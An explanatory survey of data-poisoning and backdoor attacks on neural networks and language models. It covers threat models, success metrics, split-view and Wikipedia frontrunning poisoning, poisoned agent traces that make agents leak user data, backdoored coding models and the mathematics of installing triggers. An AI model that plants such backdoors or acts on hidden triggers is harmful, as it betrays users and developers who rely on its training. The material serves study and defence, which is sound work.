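# Backdoor and data-poisoning attacks on neural networks, and how self-training affects them

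## What are data poisoning and backdoor attacks?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. An attacker adds examples or alters existing ones so that the trained model errs in a way the attacker wants. A backdoor is a hidden rule that poisoning can leave in the model. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, which may be a pattern, a word, or another condition the attacker chose in advance. It then gives the attacker's chosen answer.

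The problem comes largely from the way developers collect data. Ordinary computer security keeps strangers out with passwords and firewalls, but people who build training sets often "invite the outside world in", as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) notes. Neural networks need more examples than any staff could check by hand, and many of them come from anonymous sources on the web.

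### Why the supplier of examples has influence

An image classifier takes in the pixels of a picture and puts out a probability for each class on a fixed list: bird, frog, truck and so on. Its behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters, written θ. Before training these are random, and so are the answers. Training needs examples, each an input *x* paired with a label *y*, and a loss function *L*, which is large when the model gives the supplied label a low probability. The developer then looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all *n* examples:

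$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x_i, y_i, \theta)$$

Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small random batch of examples, computes which way to move each parameter to lower the loss on that batch, moves them all a little, and repeats this many thousands of times.

The formula uses the supplied label whether or not it is correct, so a frog labeled "bird" enters the average exactly as a correctly labeled bird does. The mislabeled frog may even have more influence on training. The most common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the supplied label. If that probability is already 90%, the loss is about 0.1 and the example barely changes the parameters. At 1%, the loss is about 4.6 and the push on that label's score is roughly ten times as strong. Turner, Tsipras and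 Mądry (2019) build on this point in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, arguing that an attacker benefits from supplying difficult examples because those the model gets wrong have an outsized effect on the result.

A language model learns from text in the same way. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the actual next token serves as the label. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the usual training sequence in its catalogue of attacks on AI. Developers first pretrain the model on a huge body of internet text. In post-training, they use a much smaller set of good answers, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well against recorded human preferences. People supply the material at every stage, but their influence is especially direct in pretraining, because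 a person who writes a web page writes both the inputs and the labels.

### Three aims

Let *D* be the honest data, *P* the poisoned examples, and θ(*P*) the parameters that result from training on both. The attacker wants a small *P* that makes the model with parameters θ(*P*) misbehave in a way that serves the attacker's goal, which differs from attack to attack. Researchers call this bilevel optimization because the attacker's problem contains the developer's training problem, which must be solved to test any candidate *P*.

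The oldest aim of data poisoning is to lower a model's accuracy on all inputs. The first known poisoning attack, which NIST dates to 2006, targeted a program that generated signatures for recognizing computer worms. Goldblum and colleagues describe a 2008 attack on the spam filter SpamBayes that used spam filled with words from legitimate mail. After learning from those messages, the filter treated ordinary words as evidence of spam and marked legitimate mail as junk.

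Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, showed how to calculate a damaging training example instead of guessing one. A support vector machine separates two classes by the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them, and that boundary shifts smoothly as a single training point moves. The attack copies an ordinary training point, gives it the wrong label, and repeatedly moves it a step in a direction calculated to raise the retrained machine's error on held-out data. On pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 clean training images, one such point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20% in the runs the paper shows. This is a large effect for one point, but the training set was tiny and the attacker knew all of it.

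The overall performance of large neural networks is harder to degrade because, as Turner and colleagues note, these networks can memorize odd examples without getting worse on the rest. Developers who track standard performance metrics will also tend to notice a general decline. But Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that spare capacity helps attackers with narrower aims, because it makes dormant misbehavior easier to embed. The two narrower kinds of attack, targeted and backdoor poisoning, both appeared in 2017, according to the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022).

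In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one chosen input without changing that input. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer can't edit the email and doesn't want to ruin the filter, since that would expose the attack, so the retailer has to influence what the filter learns.

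A backdoor affects any input that carries the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the first backdoors in neural networks, including one in a road-sign classifier that labels a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign bears a certain sticker. Later that year, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) applied a similar attack to face recognition, so that the wearer of a particular pair of glasses is recognized as a person the attacker chose. The paper compares this attack to backdoors in older software, where planted code opens a system to whoever knows a secret password.

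In a backdoor attack, the attacker has to act both during training and during use. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) calls these phases injection and activation. NIST counts backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control over both training data and test inputs. Shafahi and colleagues see this as a shortcoming, since an attacker often cannot alter the input, for instance at a staffed security desk. However, that depends on the trigger. If the trigger is a pair of glasses, the attacker can wear them at the desk without anyone objecting.

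In text, the trigger may be a specific token, a sentence or even a writing style (*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, 2026). The aims are also harder to tell apart in language models. *PoisonForge* (2026) studies poisoned instruction-response pairs that make a model insert the attacker's content whenever it performs one kind of task and behave normally otherwise. The paper describes this as poisoning with no real trigger. One could also call the task itself the trigger, which innocent users activate by accident, so the attacker doesn't have to.

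Data poisoning and backdoor attacks interfere with a model's training, whereas an adversarial example, also called an evasion attack, targets a model that was trained without interference and whose parameters stay fixed. The attacker searches for a small change to the input that makes the model misread it. Gu and colleagues think of such inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". Backdoors can be confused with adversarial examples because they also need an altered input, but two attacks on face recognition using eyeglasses show the difference. In the earlier attack, other researchers had to craft a special pair of frames for each wearer to exploit flaws in the existing model. Chen and colleagues could use shop-bought glasses on anybody, because they picked the glasses first and training then tied the model's answer to them. Some adversarial changes also work on most images, so reusability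 alone doesn't distinguish a backdoor from an adversarial example.

### What the attacker can change and know

An attack's success rate means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker can change, knows and wants. The weakest attacker can contribute training inputs but can't choose their labels. A stronger one can also choose the labels, and still stronger ones control the training code and settings, or the weights, which make up most of a network's parameters. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses "data poisoning" only for cases where the victim trains the model with their own procedure, and "model poisoning" where the attacker tampers with the training and hands over the resulting model. Other papers use "poisoning" for both. *On the Privacy of LLMs* also counts attacks made only through the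 prompt as backdoors, which stretches the term because a prompt doesn't change the weights.

Knowledge varies separately from power. A white-box attacker knows everything: training data, architecture (the layout of the network) and training settings. A black-box attacker knows next to nothing, and gray-box covers the wide ground between. The main attacks introduced so far occupy quite different places on this grid:

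| Attack | Can change | Knows | Wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues | Adds training points with chosen labels | Learning algorithm and training data | As many errors as possible on all inputs |
| Gu and colleagues | Data, training settings and weights | The architecture the customer ordered, but not the customer's validation images | Errors on triggered inputs, with accuracy high enough for the customer to accept the model |
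| Chen and colleagues | Adds a few images with chosen labels | Neither the model nor the training data | Triggered faces accepted as a chosen person, normal accuracy otherwise, a trigger that is hard to notice |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Adds images, but does not control their labels | The model and its parameters, but not the training data | One unaltered image misread, normal accuracy otherwise |
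| Turner and colleagues | Adds images whose labels look right | Architecture, training method and the kind of data | Triggered images put in a chosen class, poison that passes human inspection |

An attack from the second row doesn't show what a stranger who can only post pictures online could do. The third row comes closer, although an insider on the team that collects the data fits that description best. Turner and colleagues defend their generous assumptions about the attacker's knowledge by arguing that most developers use the same standard architectures and methods. An attacker can also practice on a substitute model and hope that the poison carries over, but Goldblum and colleagues report that attacks of the kind in the fourth row are brittle when the victim's architecture and training settings are unknown.

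Stealth appears in most cells of the last column, but its meaning varies. In some papers it means that the poisoned examples look innocent, in others that there are few of them, and in others that the trained model keeps its accuracy. An attack may have one of these properties without the others.

How suspicious poisoned examples look depends heavily on their labels. In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned examples have wrong labels. For example, the attacker adds the trigger to a picture of a frog and labels it "bird". In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only the input, and every poisoned example has a label that a human would accept. To test how easily dirty-label examples can be found, Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trustworthy images. They then used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted its picture.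 About 20 of the 300 worst fits were poisoned, while a random sample of 300 would have contained fewer than one on average. Clean-label attacks avoid these wrong labels, and attackers can carry them out without access to the labeling. However, according to NIST, they typically need more poisoned examples.

### Measuring an attack

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formulas for three measures. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs without the trigger that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants.

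If 100 images in a training set of 50,000 are poisoned, the poisoning rate is 0.2%, but the poison can make up a larger share of part of the set. If the set has ten equal classes and all the poison is in one of them, as it would be in a clean-label attack, it makes up 2% of that class. If only 4,000 of the images have labels and all the poison is among them, it makes up 2.5% of the labeled data and still 0.2% of the whole set. The difference between the labeled share and the overall share becomes important in self-training, where a model labels the remaining images.

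Suppose the poisoned model is tested on 1,000 new images, 100 from each class, and the target class, which is the label the attacker wants, is "bird". Without the trigger, the model classifies 940 of the images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94%. An identical network trained on unpoisoned data classifies 943 correctly. The attack therefore lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, a drop unlikely to raise suspicion. The tester then adds the trigger to the 900 images that do not show birds, and the model labels 855 of them "bird". The attack success rate is 855/900, or 95%.

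This count leaves out the real birds because including them can inflate the attack success rate of a failed attack, though it hardly changes the rate of a strong one. Turner and colleagues exclude test images that already belong to the target class, whereas the formula in Abbasi and colleagues averages over the whole test set. If a model with no backdoor mistakes 9 of the 900 other images for birds and recognizes 94 of the 100 birds, its attack success rate is 1% with the real birds excluded. With them included, the rate is 103/1,000, or about 10%, mostly from birds the model classified correctly.

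Researchers also differ in how strictly they measure an attack's success. Chen and colleagues count a match only when the model gives the target more than 85% probability, as a real face-recognition system might. They also measure the success rate with a wrong trigger, such as a different pair of glasses, which should be zero if only the intended trigger activates the backdoor.

When a language model writes free text, there may be no single right answer to count. Fendley and colleagues therefore use a function to check whether an output shows the intended behavior, such as containing an insult, and replace clean accuracy with one or more measures of ordinary performance. The reported success rate then depends partly on how accurately the function detects the behavior.

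## How could an attacker get corrupted examples into training data?

Most researchers who study data poisoning assume that the attacker can already change the training set, and study the harm that follows. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an outsider with little money and no inside help could get chosen examples into data that people use. They studied ten web image datasets and the public snapshots of Wikipedia, and concluded that an attacker could get examples into both.

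### Web pages behind image collections

A model that learns to connect pictures with words needs a huge number of captioned images, and the largest public collections provide links to the images instead of copies. LAION-5B, for instance, is a list of five billion web addresses, each with a caption. Its pictures would fill several hundred terabytes, and distributing copies of them would raise privacy and copyright problems. Anyone training on such a collection therefore downloads each picture from its original website, perhaps years after the makers of the list did. In the meantime, whoever runs the website can change the picture at the listed address.

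The owner of a domain may have changed since a dataset's list of image addresses was made. If the owner stops paying for the domain, someone else can take it over, along with every address under it. Carlini and colleagues call the resulting attack split-view poisoning, because the makers of the list and its later users get different images from the same address.

To estimate the cost, they counted the images hosted on lapsed domains that were for sale. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of 408 million. For $1,000, the share ranged from about 0.01% to 0.6%, depending on the collection (the paper's text gives a slightly higher range, 0.02% to 0.79%). Older collections were generally more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. But $1,000 would have bought 0.1% of the images in COYO-700M on the very day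 it was released, because its makers had spent nearly a year gathering them and some domains had lapsed in the meantime.

Controlling the images only helps an attacker if people still download them. To check whether they do, the team bought six domains from each collection, answered every request with an error message, and logged who sent it. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

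The attacker also can't change the captions, which are part of the fixed list, but can choose to replace images whose captions already mention the class the attacker wants. Carlini and colleagues tried this on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the collection. The model they trained on it gave the chosen picture the intended wrong label in 60% of cases. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent and succeeded in more than 90% of cases. Both tests used targeted poisoning, with no trigger.

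The $60 figure is now out of date. The researchers proposed that each list include a cryptographic hash of every image, a short fingerprint that changes with any change to the file, so that a downloader can discard images that don't match. Six of the collections added hashes, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. However, three collections released after the first version of the paper still lacked hashes.

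The check also discards a lot of usable data. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A user who enforced the check would lose the other 1.8 million, most of them presumably harmless, since even resizing a picture changes its hash. And the check can't catch a picture that was poisoned before the makers of the list recorded its hash, because a match only shows that the picture is the same one they saw.

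### Snapshots of open encyclopedias

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker can add malicious text to an article just before it is copied into one of the snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. Developers train on these snapshots rather than the live site. The attacker doesn't need lasting control over the article, because the edit stays in the snapshot even if volunteers remove it from the site minutes later, as they often do with vandalism. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

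The copying ran on a regular schedule, so its timing was fairly predictable. From their timing predictions and 18 months of records on how fast editors reverse changes, the team estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. The researchers calculated these figures without editing any articles, and they say bans and limits on rapid editing would probably keep a real attacker well below them.

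The share of a training set that an attacker could poison this way depends on how much of the set comes from Wikipedia. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a larger and more mixed text collection. If the poisoned articles were of average length, 6.5% of Wikipedia would be about 0.1% of the Pile, which is still ten times the share of LAION-400M that $60 would have bought.

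As remedies, the paper proposed copying articles in random order or delaying each snapshot so that trusted editors can correct it first. It estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

Most text used in pretraining has no such editors. Common Crawl, a petabyte-sized copy of much of the public web, takes in pages from anyone with a website, and there is no trusted original to check them against. One person's pages are a tiny share of it, but that may be enough. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, cites a joint study by Anthropic and two British institutes in which 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor. Later training on clean data does not always remove a backdoor.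 *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that backdoors from a poisoned pretraining corpus survived it.

### Why developers leave unlabeled data unchecked

Labels are expensive because a person has to look at every example, and unlabeled data is attractive because it avoids that work. Checking LAION-400M by eye, at one second per picture, would take one person about 57 years of full-time work, and checking LAION-5B would take nearly 700.

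Spending a second on each picture wouldn't be enough to catch poisoned examples anyway, because an attacker can make them look ordinary. A reviewer who examined each picture closely enough to have a chance of noticing could also label it with almost no extra effort. The developer would then have paid for a labeled data set and lost the savings that made unlabeled data attractive.

Developers have accepted unchecked data partly because large networks tolerate a lot of random error, as Carlini and colleagues point out. Random errors partly cancel out, but an attacker can choose examples that all push the model in the same direction. Automatic filters help remove obvious junk, but a few hundred bad files are easy to miss in a large, varied collection, as Anand notes.

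An attacker who adds only unlabeled examples can have more power than their lack of control over the labels suggests. In self-training, the model labels these examples, so no person is due to check the labels of the data that already gets the least scrutiny.

### Data sets and traces for post-training

Post-training uses so little data that one supplier can account for a large share of it. Developers may download this data from public repositories, buy it from vendors, or generate it with another model, and each of these sources gives a different outsider access to the data.

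*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these routes on AI agents, models that browse websites or operate software for a user. They learn from traces, which are records of what an earlier agent or a person saw and did at each step of a task. In the simplest case, the attacker poses as a data provider and adds traces that pair a trigger with a harmful action. With as few as 2% of the traces poisoned, the trained agent leaked confidential user information more than 80% of the time when the trigger was present. One of the training sets had about 4,000 clean traces, so 2% is roughly 80 traces. The agents were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

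An attacker can also poison the data without supplying any of it or tampering with the model that generates it. In this case, the developer records a strong teacher model carrying out tasks, and the attacker controls some of the web pages or tools the teacher encounters. Instructions hidden there cause the teacher to take the harmful action, which the developer then saves as a training example. Boisvert and colleagues report that this attack also worked, and that two guardrail models, which screen data and actions for signs of attack, failed to stop it.

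An attacker who publishes a tampered teacher model could gain even wider access. If a developer downloads the model and uses it to write all the answers for a new training set, the attacker has influenced every answer. Altered weights in one model can therefore produce poisoned data for the next, although ordinary-looking answers don't necessarily transfer the backdoor.

Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Trained to betray* that attackers can target a coding agent's post-training with poisoned data sets or poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. Either can lead to remote code execution, which lets the attacker run programs on the victim's machine. A poisoned data set installs the harmful behavior during the victim's own training, while a poisoned checkpoint already contains it when the victim starts.

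### Altered models

Several demonstrations in 2026 involved only a model's weights, though headlines called some of them poisoning. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that in July a security researcher corrupted an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and modify, in about an hour for under $100. *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (TechNews, 2026) identifies the researcher as Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep. *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (ThreatCluster, 2026) reports that ten malicious examples were enough.

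Those ten examples went into Paxton-Fear's own fine-tuning run, a short round of further training on an existing model, and didn't change any other developer's data. The $100 cost therefore isn't comparable to the $60 in the study by Carlini and colleagues, which paid for a place in training data that other people were already downloading. After spending the $100, an attacker would still have to persuade somebody to use the bad model.

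In a similar test, described in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the security company AISLE produced models that behaved normally until someone asked them to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. They then put potentially malicious code in every output. One person did the work on a single graphics processor, taking 14 minutes to a few hours per model.

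An attacker may not need corrupted training examples to create a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units of a network, could give a capable agent a backdoor. Advanced AI agents detected the unusual edits.

Users who insist on the official release can avoid impostor copies by checking the file's hash, because a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* argues on this basis that the alarm about such models is misplaced. Checking the hash is less help to the many users who want a modified version, and *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) names a popular-looking fine-tune on a public site as the way such an attack would spread. A hash also doesn't protect anyone if the original developer plants the backdoor before release, a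 possibility that AISLE raises.

### Attacks found in use

Everything described so far is a demonstration, a simulation or an estimate. Real attacks on the AI supply chain do happen, but the well-documented ones mostly use ordinary malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code hidden in a model file, which runs as soon as someone loads the model, from a backdoor, which needs no malicious program in the file. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by the security company JFrog of 400 models with malicious code among more than a million on Hugging Face, the largest public repository. That is at most 0.04%, but the count does not measure how many of the other models have backdoors, because the usual scanners look only for code that runs on loading.

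The word "poisoned" adds to the confusion because it is also used for attacks on software packages. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that in November 2026 somebody planted a program that steals login credentials in two releases of Microsoft's software for building AI agents. The attack was serious for anybody who installed those releases, but it corrupted a software package, not a model's training.

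There is much less public evidence of poisoned training itself. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale data set. They searched two image collections for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In the smaller one they found one such domain, bought by a speculator who was using it to show advertisements. In LAION-400M they found none, but more than 170 million of its images had changed in some way, and they could inspect only a few thousand of the domains involved. Microsoft had not seen the neuron edits in use, according to Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, but they are only one technique, and a new one.

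It is hard to say how much reassurance to take from this. Banerjee, writing about sabotage of AI systems, points out that victims are reluctant to admit to it and attackers have no reason to advertise it, so the most successful operations are the ones nobody hears about. A dormant backdoor is especially easy to overlook. But the record would look much the same if hardly anyone had tried, so we can't tell from it which is the case.

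## How do a few corrupted examples install a trigger?

Once poisoned examples are in a training set, the attacker needs no further access. Training favors any rule that predicts the labels, and a trigger predicts its label very well. The trigger is usually a simple feature that a network can easily detect, such as a bright patch in one corner. It always appears with the target class, and no clean example contradicts it because clean examples don't contain it. Recognizing birds by their beaks and feathers requires handling every pose and background, but the rule "patch in the corner means bird" is right every time it applies. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut.

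### The trigger as a single weight

Logistic regression, a classifier with one layer of weights, is simple enough to show how much poison this takes. Suppose it has to decide whether an image shows a bird, the target class. It multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score *s*, which it turns into a probability:

$$\sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

A score of 0 means 50%, a score of 4 means 98%, and a score of −4 means 2%.

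One input value serves as the trigger. It is 0 in every clean example and 1 in every poisoned one, and its weight *v* starts at 0. The poisoned examples are pictures of frogs labeled "bird". Because they otherwise look like frogs, the other weights give them a score of −*m*, where *m* is the margin by which they lie on the wrong side of the class boundary. The trigger adds *v*, so their total score is *v* − *m*.

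The loss on a poisoned example is −log σ(*v* − *m*), and its slope with respect to *v* is −σ(*m* − *v*). Each time gradient descent visits a poisoned example, with step size η, it therefore updates the weight as follows:

$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\,\sigma(m - v)$$

On a clean example, the slope is zero because one of its factors is the trigger value, which is 0. Training steps on clean examples therefore leave *v* unchanged.

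The steps are almost as large as η at first and half that size by the time *v* reaches *m*. If we treat the growth as continuous, the number of visits *k* needed to get there is

$$k = \frac{1}{\eta}\int_0^m \left(1 + e^{v-m}\right)dv = \frac{m + 1 - e^{-m}}{\eta}$$

For *m* = 4 and η = 0.1, the trigger cancels out the frog's own features after about 50 visits, and the model then gives a triggered frog a 50% chance of being a bird. Roughly 210 more visits would raise that chance to 95%.

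The 50 visits could be 50 poisoned examples seen once each or five seen ten times each. The formula doesn't include the number of clean examples, so it makes no difference whether a thousand or a million of them lie between one poisoned example and the next. If the developer averages the loss over small batches, each visit has a smaller effect, but the result still doesn't depend on the size of the training set. This is the simplest reason to expect the number of poisoned examples to matter more than their share of the training set. Researchers have since tested this prediction in language models.

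The derivation holds the other weights fixed, but in real training they change too. A mislabeled frog image also shifts the weights for green skin and wide mouths toward "bird", but thousands of correctly labeled frog images shift them back. Those images don't contain the trigger, so they don't reverse the increases in its weight, which add up.

### What keeps the weight down

That changes if the developer uses weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight a little at each step. Clean examples now matter, because *v* shrinks during those visits as well. If a share *p* of all visits are to poisoned examples and the decay has strength λ, then *v* stops growing where *p*σ(*m* − *v*) = λ*v*. It can reach *m* only if

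$$p \ge 2\lambda m$$

With weight decay and a long enough training run, the share of poisoned examples matters. Turner and colleagues trained their image classifiers with λ = 0.0002. At that value and *m* = 4, the formula requires 0.16% of all examples to be poisoned. A deep network can spread a trigger over many weights, so this figure does not predict the share it would need. With η = 0.1, halving *v* takes about 35,000 clean visits, so the decay would hardly affect a short training run.

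Clean examples that happen to contain the trigger are a bigger problem for the attacker. Suppose that some correctly labeled frogs carry it too, with the same margin, and make up a share *q* of the visits. Each of them pulls *v* down, and the pushes balance when

$$v = m + \ln\frac{p}{q}$$

If the training data contains *p* frogs with the trigger labeled "bird" and *q* frogs with the trigger labeled "frog", the model gives a new frog with the trigger a probability of *p*/(*p* + *q*) of being a bird, which is the fraction of those training examples labeled "bird". With 50 poisoned frogs and 450 correctly labeled ones, the probability is 10% and the attack fails. An attacker therefore wants a trigger that is rare in clean data. A developer who knew the trigger could defend against the attack by adding correctly labeled examples that contain it, but developers rarely know the trigger.

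### Triggers with wrong labels

Gu and colleagues used this method in their first experiments, on a network that classifies handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. They put the trigger in the bottom right corner after checking that it was dark in every clean image. Then they copied random training images, brightened a single pixel in that corner, gave the copies a wrong label and added them to the training set. They repeated the attack for all 90 pairs of true digit and wrong label. The network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and its accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.17 percentage points.

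Gu and colleagues also tried a version in which the trigger turns each digit into the next one up, and it worked on more than 99% of images. A single-layer model, such as logistic regression, couldn't do this. In such a model, the trigger adds a fixed amount to each digit's score, whatever the image shows. It would have to add more to the score for 1 than for 0, more for 2 than for 1, and so on, then more for 0 than for 9, which is impossible. The network must therefore have learned to combine the trigger with the digit in the image. Some of the filters in its first layer, which detect small patterns, responded specifically to the trigger.

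They reported success with 10% of the training set poisoned, which was far more than necessary. They also ran the training themselves, so they could adjust its settings when an attack failed. Turner and colleagues repeated the attack with a standard network and ordinary training on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small color training images in ten classes. They found that about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set, were enough.

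In a test on road signs, Gu and colleagues pasted a yellow square, a bomb or a flower onto images of stop signs and relabeled them as speed limits. The network misclassified 90% to 94% of stop signs with a trigger, while its average accuracy on clean images stayed between 87% and 90%, compared with 90% for an unpoisoned network. But with the bomb as trigger, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88% to 76%, which a developer who checked each class separately would probably notice. The attack also worked outside the data set, where the network classified a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

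Chen and colleagues studied an attacker who can only add images to the training data, and found that very few were needed. Their training data came from about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people. In the narrowest version of the attack, the trigger was one particular photograph of a face. They added five slightly noisy copies of it, labeled with another person's name, and the trained model identified new noisy copies as that person in all ten trials. A trigger that works on any face requires more images. With 57 added pictures of various people edited to wear purple sunglasses, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time. Those 57 pictures are roughly 0.01% of the data, although they may be a tenth of all the pictures labeled with the target person's name.

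A person looking through these pictures would see the sunglasses, so Chen and colleagues also tried blending the trigger in faintly during training and showing it more strongly in use. With 115 images containing a random pattern at 20% opacity, the attack succeeded 54% of the time when the pattern was equally faint in use and 97% of the time when it was at 50% opacity. Logistic regression behaves the same way. A faint trigger makes its weight grow more slowly and also reduces what that weight adds to the score. At 20% strength throughout, the attack needs about 1,250 visits instead of 50. If the attacker shows the trigger at full strength in use, about 210 are enough.

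Some faint triggers are harder to install than others. With 57 poisoned images, purple sunglasses shown at 20% opacity in training and full strength in use worked more than 90% of the time, while large black-framed glasses worked only 7% of the time under the same conditions. The black frames needed about ten times as many images to reach a similar success rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face.

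The trigger used in an attack must also resemble the one used in training. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, found that attacks with a fixed trigger can fail when its appearance or position changes between training and use. Ordinary data augmentation can weaken an attack for the same reason. When Turner and colleagues randomly flipped and cropped the training images, a pattern in one corner became almost useless. They then put the pattern in all four corners so that it survived every flip and crop, and augmentation raised the attack success rate. They suspect that the altered images made the real task harder, which encouraged the network to rely on the trigger.

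### Correct labels on difficult images

To avoid wrong labels, Turner and colleagues simply added the trigger to correctly labeled images, such as birds labeled "bird", but the attack failed. Even when they poisoned 1,250 of the 5,000 images in a class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. The network could already recognize the images by their own features, so training did little to make it rely on the trigger.

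The table uses the logistic formula to show how large this effect can be. It gives the number of visits before *v* reaches 4, again with η = 0.1. A *v* of 4 is enough to bring an ordinary frog with a margin of 4 to the boundary.

| Probability of "bird" for the poisoned image without the trigger | Visits until *v* = 4 |
|---|---|
| 2% (looks like a frog) | about 50 |
| 50% (could be either) | about 580 |
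| 98% (looks like a bird) | about 29,000 |

Turner and colleagues therefore altered the birds to make them hard for a network to recognize but still recognizable to a person. One method used a generative model, a network that produces images, to move each picture a fifth of the way toward another class. The other used adversarial perturbations, the small pixel changes behind adversarial examples, which they calculated on a separately trained classifier. They capped the size of these changes so that, if spread evenly, they would shift each color value by at most about 5 of the 255 brightness levels. All the images they inspected at that level still matched their labels.

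With adversarial perturbations, 75 poisoned images gave an attack success rate above 50% for half of the classes. A less visible trigger, combined with augmentation, required at least 300 images. Perturbations calculated on a different architecture and a different set of images were less effective but still worked, so the attacker didn't need exact knowledge of the victim's network.

Two further tests support the explanation. Throughout training, the network's loss on the poisoned images was low with the trigger and stayed high when the researchers removed it, so the network was recognizing those birds by the trigger. In the other test, the researchers added random noise to make images harder to recognize, and found that a little noise helped the attack but a lot weakened it. A very noisy image of a bird has hardly any features left, so the network can classify it with only a weak link between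 trigger and label, and a weak link can't outweigh the clear features of a real frog during an attack. Adversarial perturbations work better because they add features of a wrong class, which the trigger has to outweigh during training, just as it does in an attack.

An attacker can also poison too many examples. When Turner and colleagues poisoned every image in the target class, the network relied entirely on the trigger to recognize that class and misclassified all of the class's images that lacked it.

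All these methods rely on the poisoned image keeping its label, so they tend to fail when a self-training model assigns the labels itself.

### Poison for one chosen image

In targeted poisoning there is no trigger to add, so the features of the one image that the attacker wants misread have to play its part. Shafahi and colleagues call their method feature collision. Suppose the attacker wants the network to mistake a certain fish, *t*, for a dog. The attacker starts from an ordinary picture of a dog, *b*, and looks for a poisoned image *p* that solves

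$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the list of feature values that the network passes to its last layer. The first term makes the poisoned image resemble the fish in those features, the second keeps its pixels close to the dog, and β sets the balance between them. A person correctly labels the image "dog". To fit that label, training has to move the last layer's boundary so that this point in feature space, which lies right beside the fish, counts as a dog.

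Shafahi and colleagues tested poisoning on a network whose earlier layers were frozen, so that only the last layer learned to tell dogs from fish. In all 1,099 trials, one poisoned image among 1,801 training examples was enough to make the network misclassify a chosen image. Its median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%, and overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that this setting favors the attacker. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the number of training examples, so it could fit every example, including the poisoned one.

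One poisoned image no longer worked when all layers could learn. The network changed its earlier layers, rather than the final boundary, until the poisoned dog had dog-like features again, while the fish's features stayed where they were. Shafahi and colleagues raised the success rate to as much as 60% by using about 50 poisoned images and overlaying a faint copy of the chosen image on each. Feature collision is unreliable against an unknown network because two images with similar features in one network may have very different features in another.

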